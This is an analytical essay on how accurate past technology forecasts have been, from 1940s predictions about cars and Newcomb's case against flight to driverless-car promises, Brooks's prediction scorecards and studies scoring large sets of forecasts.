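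In November 1942 the Saturday Evening Post asked seven car designers what Americans would drive after the war, and the magazine's *Flying Cars with Venetian Blinds* looks back at their answers. Harley Earl, a vice president of General Motors, said that the country would have 50 million cars by 1952, almost twice as many as in 1941. He was off by 10%. Many planners then expected a post-war recession, and a forecast of no growth would have missed by roughly a third to a half, so Earl's figure shows real skill or luck. He also forecast low, racy styles, but he deserves less credit for that because he ran styling at the largest American carmaker.

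His colleagues expected bodies of moulded plastic and plywood, transparent roofs with venetian blinds, and steering levers instead of wheels, an idea Claudy had proposed in January 1918. One reader of the article recalls that Mercury sold a coupe with a plastic roof in the mid-1950s, and that it grew very hot in the sun. In 1945 buyers got the 1942 models with new grilles, and Detroit took another four years to produce entirely new cars. The article's scoring is also generous, since it lists tyres that adjust their own pressure to the road under "Predictions that Came True" while saying that this feature "hasn't yet arrived".

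Some of the designers thought that after the war, aircraft makers would sell practical planes for about the price of a car. One expected homes and offices to have roofs designed for air travel, and highway service stations to serve both cars and planes. People had similar hopes for the private helicopter, since it could land on a roof or a lawn. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives commuting by helicopter and underwater cities as examples of excessive optimism, but adds that people underestimated computers and wireless telephones.

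Helicopters were a technical success, and armies, hospitals and oil companies use thousands of them. But they stayed expensive to buy and maintain, hard to fly and very loud. A city in which everyone commuted by helicopter would have had all these problems at once, which forecasters were unlikely to notice if they looked at only one helicopter landing on a lawn.

The table scores the main forecasts on the five parts. A dash means the forecaster made no claim of that kind, or none that could be wrong.

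| Forecast | Feasibility | Form | Date | Adoption | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watkins: motor vehicles replace harness horses by 2000 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong: cities did not become quiet |
| Watkins: expresses at 150 mph by 2000 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong in the United States | Wrong: no one-day trip to San Francisco |
| Wells: separate motor roads by 1910 | Right | Right | Wrong by over 20 years | Right | Right that cities would spread, wrong on how far |
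| Wells: moving platforms in 30 to 40 years | Right | – | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| Earl: 50 million cars by 1952 | – | Right on styling | Right | Within 10% | – |
| 1942 designers: planes at car prices after the war | Wrong on price | – | Wrong | Wrong | Mostly wrong |

Most of the errors are to the right of the first two columns. This fits the impression, from the forum post cited earlier, that past futurists judged feasibility better than dates or social effects. But these are a handful of forecasts that later writers found interesting. All of them predicted that something would happen, and forecasts that something would not happen can also be wrong about feasibility.

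### Newcomb's case against powered flight

Newcomb is the standard example of an expert who declared flight impossible just before it happened. He argued this in McClure's Magazine in September 1901 and again in the Independent on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. His *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) reprints most of the argument.

Newcomb's *Is the Airship Coming* begins its argument with size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing must support twice as much. Newcomb concluded that the smallest machine would succeed first, and that it would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and carry nothing heavier than an insect. Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-powered model, which weighed about 25 pounds, had already flown more than half a mile in 1896.

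The law of size is correct but doesn't support the conclusion. The lift from each square foot of wing grows with the square of the speed, so a machine of twice the size can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb himself wrote that a tilted plane could bear any weight if it moved fast enough. Flying faster takes more power for each pound of machine, which made a light engine essential. He considered steam engines and electric batteries, but not the petrol engine, which was already used in cars.

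He also objected that the pilot could never stop. "Once he slackens his speed, down he begins to fall," he wrote, and any breakdown would be fatal. But a pilot who loses his engine can lower the nose and glide. Otto Lilienthal had made many glides in Germany in the 1890s before one killed him. In 1901 Wells, a novelist, named Lilienthal, Langley and three others as his grounds for expecting a successful aeroplane, so the evidence was available to non-specialists by then.

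Newcomb's last argument relied on a reference class, the problems that inventors had long failed to solve. He held that inventors almost never solve such a problem unless somebody first discovers something new, and people had wanted to fly for thousands of years. He compared flight with squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible, but nobody had proved that flight was impossible. Inventors also now had light engines, which their predecessors had lacked. A long history of failure is weak evidence about the next attempt if the cause of the failures has just gone away.

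Newcomb claimed that no combination of *known* materials, machines and forces could make a *practicable* machine for flying *long distances*, which is narrower than the claim people remember. The Wrights' longest flight that December covered 852 feet, which does not contradict him. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* said that Newcomb had called the aeroplane "a mechanical absurdity". That summary leaves out his conditions, although by then long flights had refuted even his narrower claim.

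He also allowed that new science might make flight practical. Today in Science History quotes the Independent article as saying that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than a bird. In the book this became "not impossible". If both texts are accurate, Newcomb grew less hopeful about such forces after the Wrights had flown.

By 1908 he accepted that flight was feasible but denied that it would be useful. According to *The Limits of Flight* (1908), an account of his new article in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, he calculated that an airship would have to be at least half a mile long to compete with ocean steamers. He ruled out the aeroplane for both commerce and war, partly because it could not stop for repairs. He was right that airships would not replace steamships, but he was wrong about the adoption of aeroplanes,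 as he had earlier been wrong about their feasibility.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose own forecasts have a disputed record, divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two classes. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the facts he needs but refuses to accept where they lead. In a failure of imagination, he reasons correctly from the facts he has but doesn't allow for a decisive one that nobody has discovered yet. Clarke argued that Newcomb was guilty of a failure of nerve because the basic facts of aeronautics were available to him. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints the chapter containing this argument.

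Clarke was right that the facts were available, but "nerve" is a doubtful word for what Newcomb lacked. He made technical errors about engines, speed and gliding, which more courage would not have corrected. Clarke's distinction is also hard to use in advance. A forecaster who is told that something is impossible can check whether the argument overlooks known facts, as Newcomb's did, but not whether it overlooks facts that are still undiscovered.

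Clarke collected failures, so his examples don't show how often experts are wrong when they say "never". Newcomb made several such claims that held up. In the McClure's article, he sided with the scientists who had called it absurd to try to make rain by setting off dynamite, an experiment Congress had paid for. In the book, he dismissed a plan for a vacuum-filled balloon as futile because no known material could withstand the pressure of the air outside. Nobody has yet built such a balloon. These forecasts appear in no lists of famous predictions because correct claims of "never" aren't funny.

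In a later talk, Clarke gave the telephone as another example of failed imagination. As he told it, the chief engineer of the British Post Office said that Americans needed the telephone but that Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The example does not fit Clarke's own definition, because the telephone already existed and the engineer did not deny that it worked, but misjudged its adoption. His reason had some merit, since cheap messengers do make a telephone less valuable, at least until enough other people have one.

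### What people expected of the telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied such expectations systematically in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He and his colleagues collected predictions that experts, journalists and others made from 1876 to the Second World War about how the telephone would change people's lives, then examined which had been right and why.

Alexander Graham Bell made one of the best forecasts. In 1878 he wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company, describing wires that would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office, where an operator could connect any two of them. Later, wires would join the central offices of different cities. At the time, people mostly used telephones in pairs, on private lines. Bell had described the network's form and use decades before it reached most homes.

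Forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime were much less accurate. They came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts in law enforcement. Callers could summon the police faster, but criminals could use telephones too.

Pool thought the good forecasters did well because they considered the technology and its market together. Bell needed customers, so he had to think about who would pay for a line, what it would cost and why a second subscriber made the first one's telephone more useful. A reformer needed only the device and a problem it might solve. Pool's explanation is plausible, and it also fits the helicopter, where forecasters knew that the machine worked but neglected its running costs. But Bell's success doesn't prove that entrepreneurs forecast better than other people, because he could help make his forecast come true, as Earl could with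 car styling. Historians also have less reason to study the confident letters of inventors whose companies failed.

A retrospective study also needs a cutoff date. ibiblio recommends Pool's book but notes that the telephone is changing again with the arrival of mobile phones, so some of the book's verdicts may need revision.

Pool also made forecasts. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future* (2018) describes how the historian Jill Lepore reread a set of forecasts from 1968 and found his among the more prescient. She found that most of the machines people expected had been invented, and that most of them had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, for example, correctly forecast that people would send pictures and text and operate distant computers on nearly the scale of the telephone. He added that he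 could not guess how this would affect the world.

### Famous quotations and their sources

Wondermark's *True Stuff* concluded that somebody fabricated the memo in which Western Union, the telegraph company, supposedly rejected the telephone in 1876. The memo is all that many people know of the telephone's early history. *True Stuff* found no trace of it in newspapers from 1876 to 1900, and no word-for-word copy in any document up to 1950. The supposed recipient, Chauncey Depew, was a railroad lawyer who did not join Western Union's board until 1881 and was never its president.

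American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* relates that William Orton, the company's president, turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 late in 1876. The fabricated memo therefore gets the decision right, but the forger supplied the reasons, and Orton may never have held them. This makes the memo poor evidence of why experts misjudge inventions.

Other lists were compiled no more carefully. *The Perils of Prediction*, a book chapter, opens with a series of "famous failures" that includes a similar dismissal of the telephone. It gives names and years but cites no documents, and it misspells the name of Ken Olsen, the computer maker it quotes against home computers. Some of its quotations may well be accurate, but a reader would have to find each original, as with Newcomb, to learn which ones are, what the speaker was claiming, and under what conditions.

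A list of mistaken predictions leaves out the same people's correct ones, so even if every quotation is properly sourced, the list shows only that competent people are sometimes confident and wrong.

Such lists often include the Michigan banker who is said to have told Henry Ford's lawyer, Horace Rackham, in 1903 that the horse was here to stay and the car was only a fad. The story seems to rest on a biography of Ford published almost twenty years later, when everyone knew how the investment had turned out. Rackham bought the shares anyway and became rich. If the banker did say it, he was badly wrong about cars, but Rackham had asked whether to invest in one new car company, and most car companies founded in those years failed. A banker who advised against investing in any of them would usually have been right, though not about Ford.

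## Forecasts of driverless cars and robots

A forecast of driverless cars is also a forecast about AI, because a machine has to see and decide in place of the driver. In 1939 General Motors expected to build much of the guidance into the road. Its Futurama exhibit at the New York World's Fair carried visitors over Norman Bel Geddes's model of America as it might look in about 1960, with vast suburbs and a national network of motorways. The narrator of *To New Horizons*, the company's film about the exhibit, says that radio control would keep cars a safe distance apart and that curved sides would help drivers stay in their lanes.

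The motorways arrived roughly on time, since Congress funded the interstate system in 1956, but automated driving did not. In 1939 it was sensible to assume that cars would be guided from outside, because no machine could recognise a pedestrian, while radio could already control a car, though badly. In a 1925 demonstration, an operator in a following car steered an empty car through New York traffic by radio, and it narrowly missed several trucks and a milk wagon before hitting a sedan.

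General Motors had a working prototype of an automated highway by 1960. In 1969 its Buick division designed a concept car that would take its route from punch cards, and in 1991 the federal government allocated $650 million for research on automated highways. No such highway opened to the public, probably because an equipped lane is of little use until many people own cars that can use it, and few people will buy such a car before the lanes exist. Cars that carry their own sensors don't need equipped lanes, so a company can start with a single street.

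Long before anyone sold rides, engineers showed that this second approach could work. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. He thinks people began to see such cars as practical in 2007, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for driverless vehicles called the Urban Challenge. In 2012 he rode onto a freeway and safely back in a test car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo.

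### What companies promised

At about that time, executives began to give dates.

| Who | When and where | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012, signing of California's driverless-car law | Ordinary people will experience driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| Nissan | August 2013, company announcement | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance, but no car that could do without a driver |
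| Ford | August 2016, company announcement | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels or pedals, in a ride service | 2021 | Ford dropped the plan, and its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016, essay | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides; private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2021; 2025 | Neither happened |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016, call with reporters | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
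| General Motors | November 2017, investor presentation | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022; GM closed the service after an accident |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019, investor event | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None in 2020; about 30 cars in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each |

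All of these promises missed their dates. Brin's came closest. He had claimed only that people would be able to ride in self-driving cars, and in 2017 Waymo was already driving members of the public around Phoenix, though with an employee at the wheel. The forecasts of adoption (Musk's million robotaxis and Zimmer's majority of rides) and of consequences (the end of private car ownership) were much further off.

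In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reproduces twenty predictions about self-driving cars by major executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he reports that none of those had come true, even late. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as self-driving if people can help it remotely. A more lenient judge would probably say that some of the predictions came true late.

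Executives also had reasons to name early dates whether or not they believed them. In *Eighty-two named predictions*, Cuth (2026) points out that optimistic dates raise capital and attract staff, and that people who say they don't know when something will work seldom get invited to speak. His collection can't show how often such promises fail because, as he admits, he gathered mostly failed ones. But his explanation is plausible, and it means these promises are a poor sample of what engineers expected at the time.

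### Brooks's forecasts and how he scores them

Brooks thought the companies' dates were far too early. He had co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, and directed MIT's AI laboratory. On 1 January 2018, he published his own dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050 (Brooks 2018). Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, some say "by" a given year, and a few say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

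In his latest scorecard, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks settled seven forecasts before their dates because he judged that the outcome was no longer in doubt. Some of the verdicts in the table are not his.

| Prediction | Date | Situation in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | Not before 2021 | None | Right |
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with restrictions | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 | Right only if suburbs or remote help disqualify it |
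| Taxi services in 10 major cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 | Right |
| Taxi services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served 15 markets by December | Probably right |
| Taxi service in a major city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | San Francisco had something close to it in 2024 | About eight years too late, unless remote help disqualifies it |
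| A city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | 2027 to 2031 | Brooks knows of no city planning it | First date nearly safe, second in doubt |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models (LLMs) took off in 2023 | Right on date, doubtful on content |
| Conversational agent with long-term context in wide use | 2025 | Brooks says not yet | Too optimistic, by his own account |
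| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None by July, according to Brooks | Right |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind, according to Brooks | Probably right |
| Robot that carries parcels from van to hallway, in service | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration, according to Brooks | Probably right |

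Brooks says that his predictions "held up pretty well" but were a little too optimistic. They did far better than the executives' promises, but they were also easier to get right. A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event comes early, while a "by 2020" forecast like the executives' fails if the event comes late, which is how technology forecasts usually fail. Someone who knew nothing about cars could have written "not before 2100" for every item and been right about most of this table. Brooks did worse on the few occasions when he also gave a latest date. For example, he predicted that tourists would be making suborbital spaceflights more than once a week by 2026, which he now concedes was too optimistic.

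He gave himself credit for the "next big thing" because LLMs became famous in 2023. But LLMs are deep learning, and he himself describes them as the same kind of network with many more layers. He was stricter about conversational agents, which he marked as a failure because chatbots lacked a proper memory of past events, though many users would have been more generous by then.

Brooks's score on taxis depends on whether a car that gets human help counts as driverless. He describes how customer agents take calls from Waymo's passengers, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers left open. He argues that companies had promised cars that needed no human help. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a forum discussion that calvinfo started, a commenter accuses him of "rules lawyering" and cites about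 10,000 miles per disengagement (when a car leaves self-driving mode) for Waymo in 2024.

Brooks wrote in January that people believed remote help came every few miles. The regulator's newer data suggest that it is much rarer. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026, or one every 206 miles. The count may leave out advice that staff gave while a car kept moving. Even so, the rate is roughly fifty times the commenter's figure, though that figure measures something else.

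Brooks could defend either definition if he used it consistently, but he has started to use both. In July he agreed to count services with remote operators towards his 50-city forecast, which he still expects to get right. The same rule would make his 2032 forecast wrong, and he left that forecast unresolved.

He may also have declared the outcome of the 50-city forecast too early. In July he expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten during 2026, but it reached 15 markets. Waymo would still have to grow enormously in 2027 to prove him wrong, although counting by municipality would raise its total, because the Phoenix area alone contains several of the 100 biggest cities.

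Brooks never denied that driverless cars were feasible. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 interview, he said they would transform cities in the long run, starting in special areas with their own traffic laws. He made a mistake similar to Futurama's about the form driverless cars would take. He expected reserved lanes and districts to come first, but Waymo put its cars among human drivers on ordinary streets.

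### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report from December. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, puts Waymo's fleet at over 4,000 cars. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown that put more than 1,200 of them in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles in September. San Antonio and Denver had only dozens each.

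Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. In July, Brooks said that Amazon's Zoox was still not really available to the public, and that Tesla's taxis all had a human driver on board or in a car close behind. The steering wheel, which Claudy wanted to replace with a finger lever, is absent from Zoox's vehicles because nobody in them steers.

California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard reports 1,528,823 Waymo rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But the quarter's total of 4.08 million rides was 3% below the previous quarter's, and the cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger. Waymo reported 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, so these figures can't be compared with human drivers' crashes, many of which go unreported. Waymo says its cars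 have fewer injury crashes and fewer airbag deployments than human drivers.

### Why service came so long after the demonstrations

The talk about the Munich car took place 33 years before Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. Rare problems account for much of the delay, because a demonstration is short and a service is not. At California's recent rate of 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, and assuming that stops occur at random, a car would complete a 20-mile demonstration without one with this probability:

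(1 − 0.0049)²⁰ ≈ 0.91

The car would look fully independent nine times out of ten. But at the same rate, Waymo's Californian fleet stops about 1,760 times a day, and someone has to deal with each stop.

Proving safety takes even longer. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet were exactly that dangerous, the chance of no deaths in N million miles would be about e^(−0.012N), which falls to 5% when N is 250. A company would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before it could say with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower death rate than average. At Waymo's current rate in California, that would take nearly two years. Lesser injuries are more common, so companies can compare those rates sooner.

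Some rare situations also affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. In a statement that Brooks reprints, Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in faster than staff could answer them. GSMinfo reports that cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, and that people had to remove about 60 cars by hand. A remote staff large enough for an ordinary day may be far too small when many cars need help at once.

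Freeways are still a problem, although the Munich car and Brooks's 2012 ride had both managed them. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026. The next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market. It had already suspended them from May to the end of July. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it may well correct the fault. But an empty freeway lane is easier to drive in than one with road works, which the 1987 car did not have to recognise.

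Waymo also has to prepare for each new city separately. In Germany, it is starting by mapping streets and testing with specialists at the wheel (AFP 2026, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*). Regulators then have to approve the service. San Diego's service got its final approval in August (Aere 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*) and opened less than two weeks later, along with Denver's and Tampa's (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo had announced the Tampa service about nine months before it opened. Expansion goes faster where the company already operates. In October, it added nearly 250 square miles in five places within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

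One serious accident can end a service. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Brooks says the company was not entirely open about it. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

Robotaxis are also expensive to run. Waymo's Jaguars retail from $57,000 before it adds sensors, and it has to pay for remote staff, cleaning, charging and empty miles. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, though some of that loss came from the division's other businesses. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* quotes Brooks in January 2023 as saying that self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability." It is too early to score that forecast, but investors disagree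 with it. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that they put in $16 billion in February and that lenders added $5 billion in October.

### Humanoid and household robots

Robots for the home are at an earlier stage. In a December 2025 article that Brooks quotes, the Wall Street Journal reported that many leaders of humanoid robot companies thought their own industry was overhyped. The chief technology officer of Agility Robotics said the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that also did useful work. The head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

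Brooks gave a longer list of problems in January 2026. He says the humanoids he has in mind can't get up after a fall, operate for minutes instead of hours, and depend on a remote operator whenever they handle objects in front of an audience. Factory safety rules are another difficulty. An industrial robot has a red button that cuts power to its motors, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button.

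One chief executive forecasts that humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030. With about 130 million households, that means 13 million robots in roughly four years, or over 3 million a year. iRobot has sold 55 million cleaning robots worldwide since 2002, an average of a little over 2 million a year. To meet the forecast, humanoids would have to sell faster in the United States alone, almost from the start, than these far simpler and cheaper machines have sold worldwide on average.

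Brooks has a stake in the question, because his current company sells wheeled robots to warehouses. He also doesn't count demonstrations in staged homes or robots with four small legs, though others might. But many of the company leaders the Journal interviewed were no more hopeful than he is, even though they had strong reasons to be.

### Were the forecasts merely early?

Defenders of the driverless-car promises often say they were right about feasibility and wrong only by some years. This is fair for taxis in big cities. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. The companies' dates for ride services ran from 2019 to 2021, which was three to five years too early. Brooks's "not before 2032" was about eight years too late on an ordinary reading, so the companies came closer than he did. In January 2024, less than six months before Waymo's opening, the Los Angeles Times'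 *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets of San Francisco.

The defence that a forecast was only a few years off doesn't work for adoption. Waymo's 4,000 cars are 0.4% of the million that Musk promised for 2020. Its fleet was about 1,500 in May 2025, so it has been growing by a factor of about 1.86 a year. At that rate it would reach a million cars in late 2035, fifteen years after Musk's date, though growth may well speed up or stall.

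It also leaves out a change in what people mean by "self-driving car". Brooks points out that in 2018 the term often meant a car that a family could own and send anywhere. The cars that arrived were taxis that work in mapped areas with support from staff. Anyone who says these taxis fulfil the older promise is adjusting the definition in the forecasters' favour, much as Brooks adjusts it in his own.

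The defense that a forecast was "wrong by some years" also needs a limit, or it could excuse any forecast that hasn't come true yet. People who forecast flying cars could have used it at any time since 1917, and in July 2026 Brooks knew of none in commercial service, even counting the electric helicopters that companies now call flying cars. One way to set a limit is to divide the time a technology took by the time the forecaster allowed. Brin allowed five years, but driverless rides for the public took eight in the Phoenix suburbs and almost twelve in San Francisco, or 1.6 and almost 2.4 times as long. Futurama allowed about twenty years for automated driving, which took about eighty and came in a different form.

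Multiplying a robot maker's predicted wait by two or three is not a reliable correction, because those ratios come only from a technology that did arrive. Nobody can calculate such a ratio for the flying car, which has not arrived.

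## Studies that scored large collections of forecasts

People remember the driverless-car promises partly because they failed so publicly. To get a fairer sample, several researchers have collected every usable forecast from a set of old documents and scored them all by one rule. Their results range from 14% correct to 89%, mostly because they collected different forecasts and used different standards for correctness, so no single figure is the accuracy of technology forecasting. Comparisons within one study, such as between forecasts about computers and forecasts about weapons, are more useful because the same judges applied the same rule to both.

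### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true by 1976. This was a lenient rule, since even the latest predictions had had 36 years.

Wise also found that predictions of a new technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. This supports the impression given by the forum post on futurists, which included no count, that forecasters judge feasibility better than consequences. But part of the gap arises because a machine that never appears can't have the effects people predicted for it. If half of the predicted machines appear, and forecasters are right about the effects of 60% of those, they will be right about the effects of only 30% of all the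 predicted machines. Predictions of effects could therefore score worse even if people reasoned about society as well as they reasoned about machines.

Predictions that things would stay the same came true about as often as predictions of change. This is surprising, because predicting no change seems safe, and many of Brooks's "no earlier than" dates were easy to get right for that reason. But people seldom publish such predictions unless someone else has proposed a change, so the predictions usually concern matters that are in doubt. Newcomb, for example, wrote about flight because inventors were trying to fly.

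Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the specific field made no difference. Experts may still have known something useful. People who made public predictions in those decades chose their own subjects, so an electrical engineer may have attempted harder questions about electricity than a journalist did. A fair comparison would require both to answer the same questions.

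### The hundred innovations of 1967

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list after the century ended. The panel found that fewer than half of the innovations had occurred by then.

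Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how the judging worked. Eight experts from industry and universities independently gave each forecast one of five grades:

1. Bingo: a remarkable prediction that came true.
2. Okay: a good prediction that came true.
3. Not yet: it might still happen.
4. Oops: wrong.
5. What?: the judge wonders what the forecasters were thinking.

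A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard.

Under this rule, a forecast can fail even when most judges believe that it came true. Suppose six judges grade a forecast 2, one grades it 1 and one grades it 4. The average is (12 + 1 + 4) / 8 = 2.125, so the forecast fails, although seven of the eight judges believe that it came true. Grades 1 and 2 both mean that the forecast came true, and differ only in how impressive the prediction was. A single dissenting judge can therefore fail a correct but dull forecast that gets 2s from everyone else, while a more striking forecast may get enough 1s to offset the dissent. Muehlhauser notes that averaging grades of this kind is technically improper, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

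The wording of the list probably caused more trouble. The judges differed greatly on how many of the innovations had happened. They agreed most about plain statements such as "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" and least about vague ones such as new techniques for keeping fit or acquiring physical skills, which could describe almost any exercise class.

Albright sorted the list into nine fields, including aerospace, defence, materials, health and "lifestyle". His best-known result is that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. He attributes this to trends that forecasters could already see in 1967, when computing and communication equipment had long been getting more capable and cheaper.

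The explanation is plausible, but the computing forecasts may also have been easier. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated items, and businesses were already buying computers in 1967, so the forecast only required an existing trend to continue. Two of the four worst-rated items were human hibernation for hours or days and for months or years, which nobody had ever achieved. Without a poll from 1967, we can't tell whether computing was more predictable or just had easier forecasts. Each field also had few forecasts. If Kahn and Wiener had divided their list evenly, each field would have had about eleven, and changing one verdict would move a field's score by about nine percentage points.

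Unlike most forecasters of the period, Kahn and Wiener left evidence of how confident they were. They wrote that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred items to happen, or they may have thought that most of the items had a "great likelihood", which could mean a probability anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

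He prefers the first reading because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the hundred "very likely" innovations should each have had more than an 83% chance. The Brier score shows how much the choice of reading matters if 45 of the hundred came true:

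- At 90% for every item, the score is 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45.
- At 83%, it is 0.45 × 0.17² + 0.55 × 0.83² = 0.39.
- At 65%, it is 0.45 × 0.35² + 0.55 × 0.65² = 0.29.

Assigning 50% to every forecast would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener were therefore overconfident even on the most generous reading, unless they weren't forecasting at all. The book disclaims any attempt to "predict" particular aspects of the future. Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer applies to the book's broad scenarios, because a list headed "very likely" is hard to read as anything but predictions.

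### Military technology for the year 2020

The most favourable results come from Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000: a news magazine article, a think tank report, an Army project, a policy analyst's book and a military adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. After they dropped forecasts too vague to assess and merged duplicates, 81 remained.

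Ten senior Army scientists with doctorates scored the statements independently, using only public information. Each statement got between four and ten assessments, for a total of 637. A forecast counted as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in operational use, even as an experiment. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored how many armies had bought the system, because armies often wait for a war before they buy, and the study was meant to test forecasts of technology separately from forecasts of politics.

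Kott and Perconti also allowed partial credit. An assessor could score a forecast 0 ("not true at all"), 0.20 to 0.25 ("somewhat true"), 0.5 ("half true"), 0.75 to 0.80 ("mostly true"), or 1. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing score and gave extra weight to the people who knew the field best. The average score for the 81 statements was 0.76.

The share of correct forecasts depends on how much credit a forecast needs to count as correct, so an average of 0.76 doesn't mean that 76% were correct.

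| Standard for "correct" | Statements out of 81 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely true | 56 to 59 | 69% to 73% |
| More than half true | 59 | 73% |
| At least half true | 66 | 81% |
| The research direction has advanced and is still active | At least 72 | 89% |

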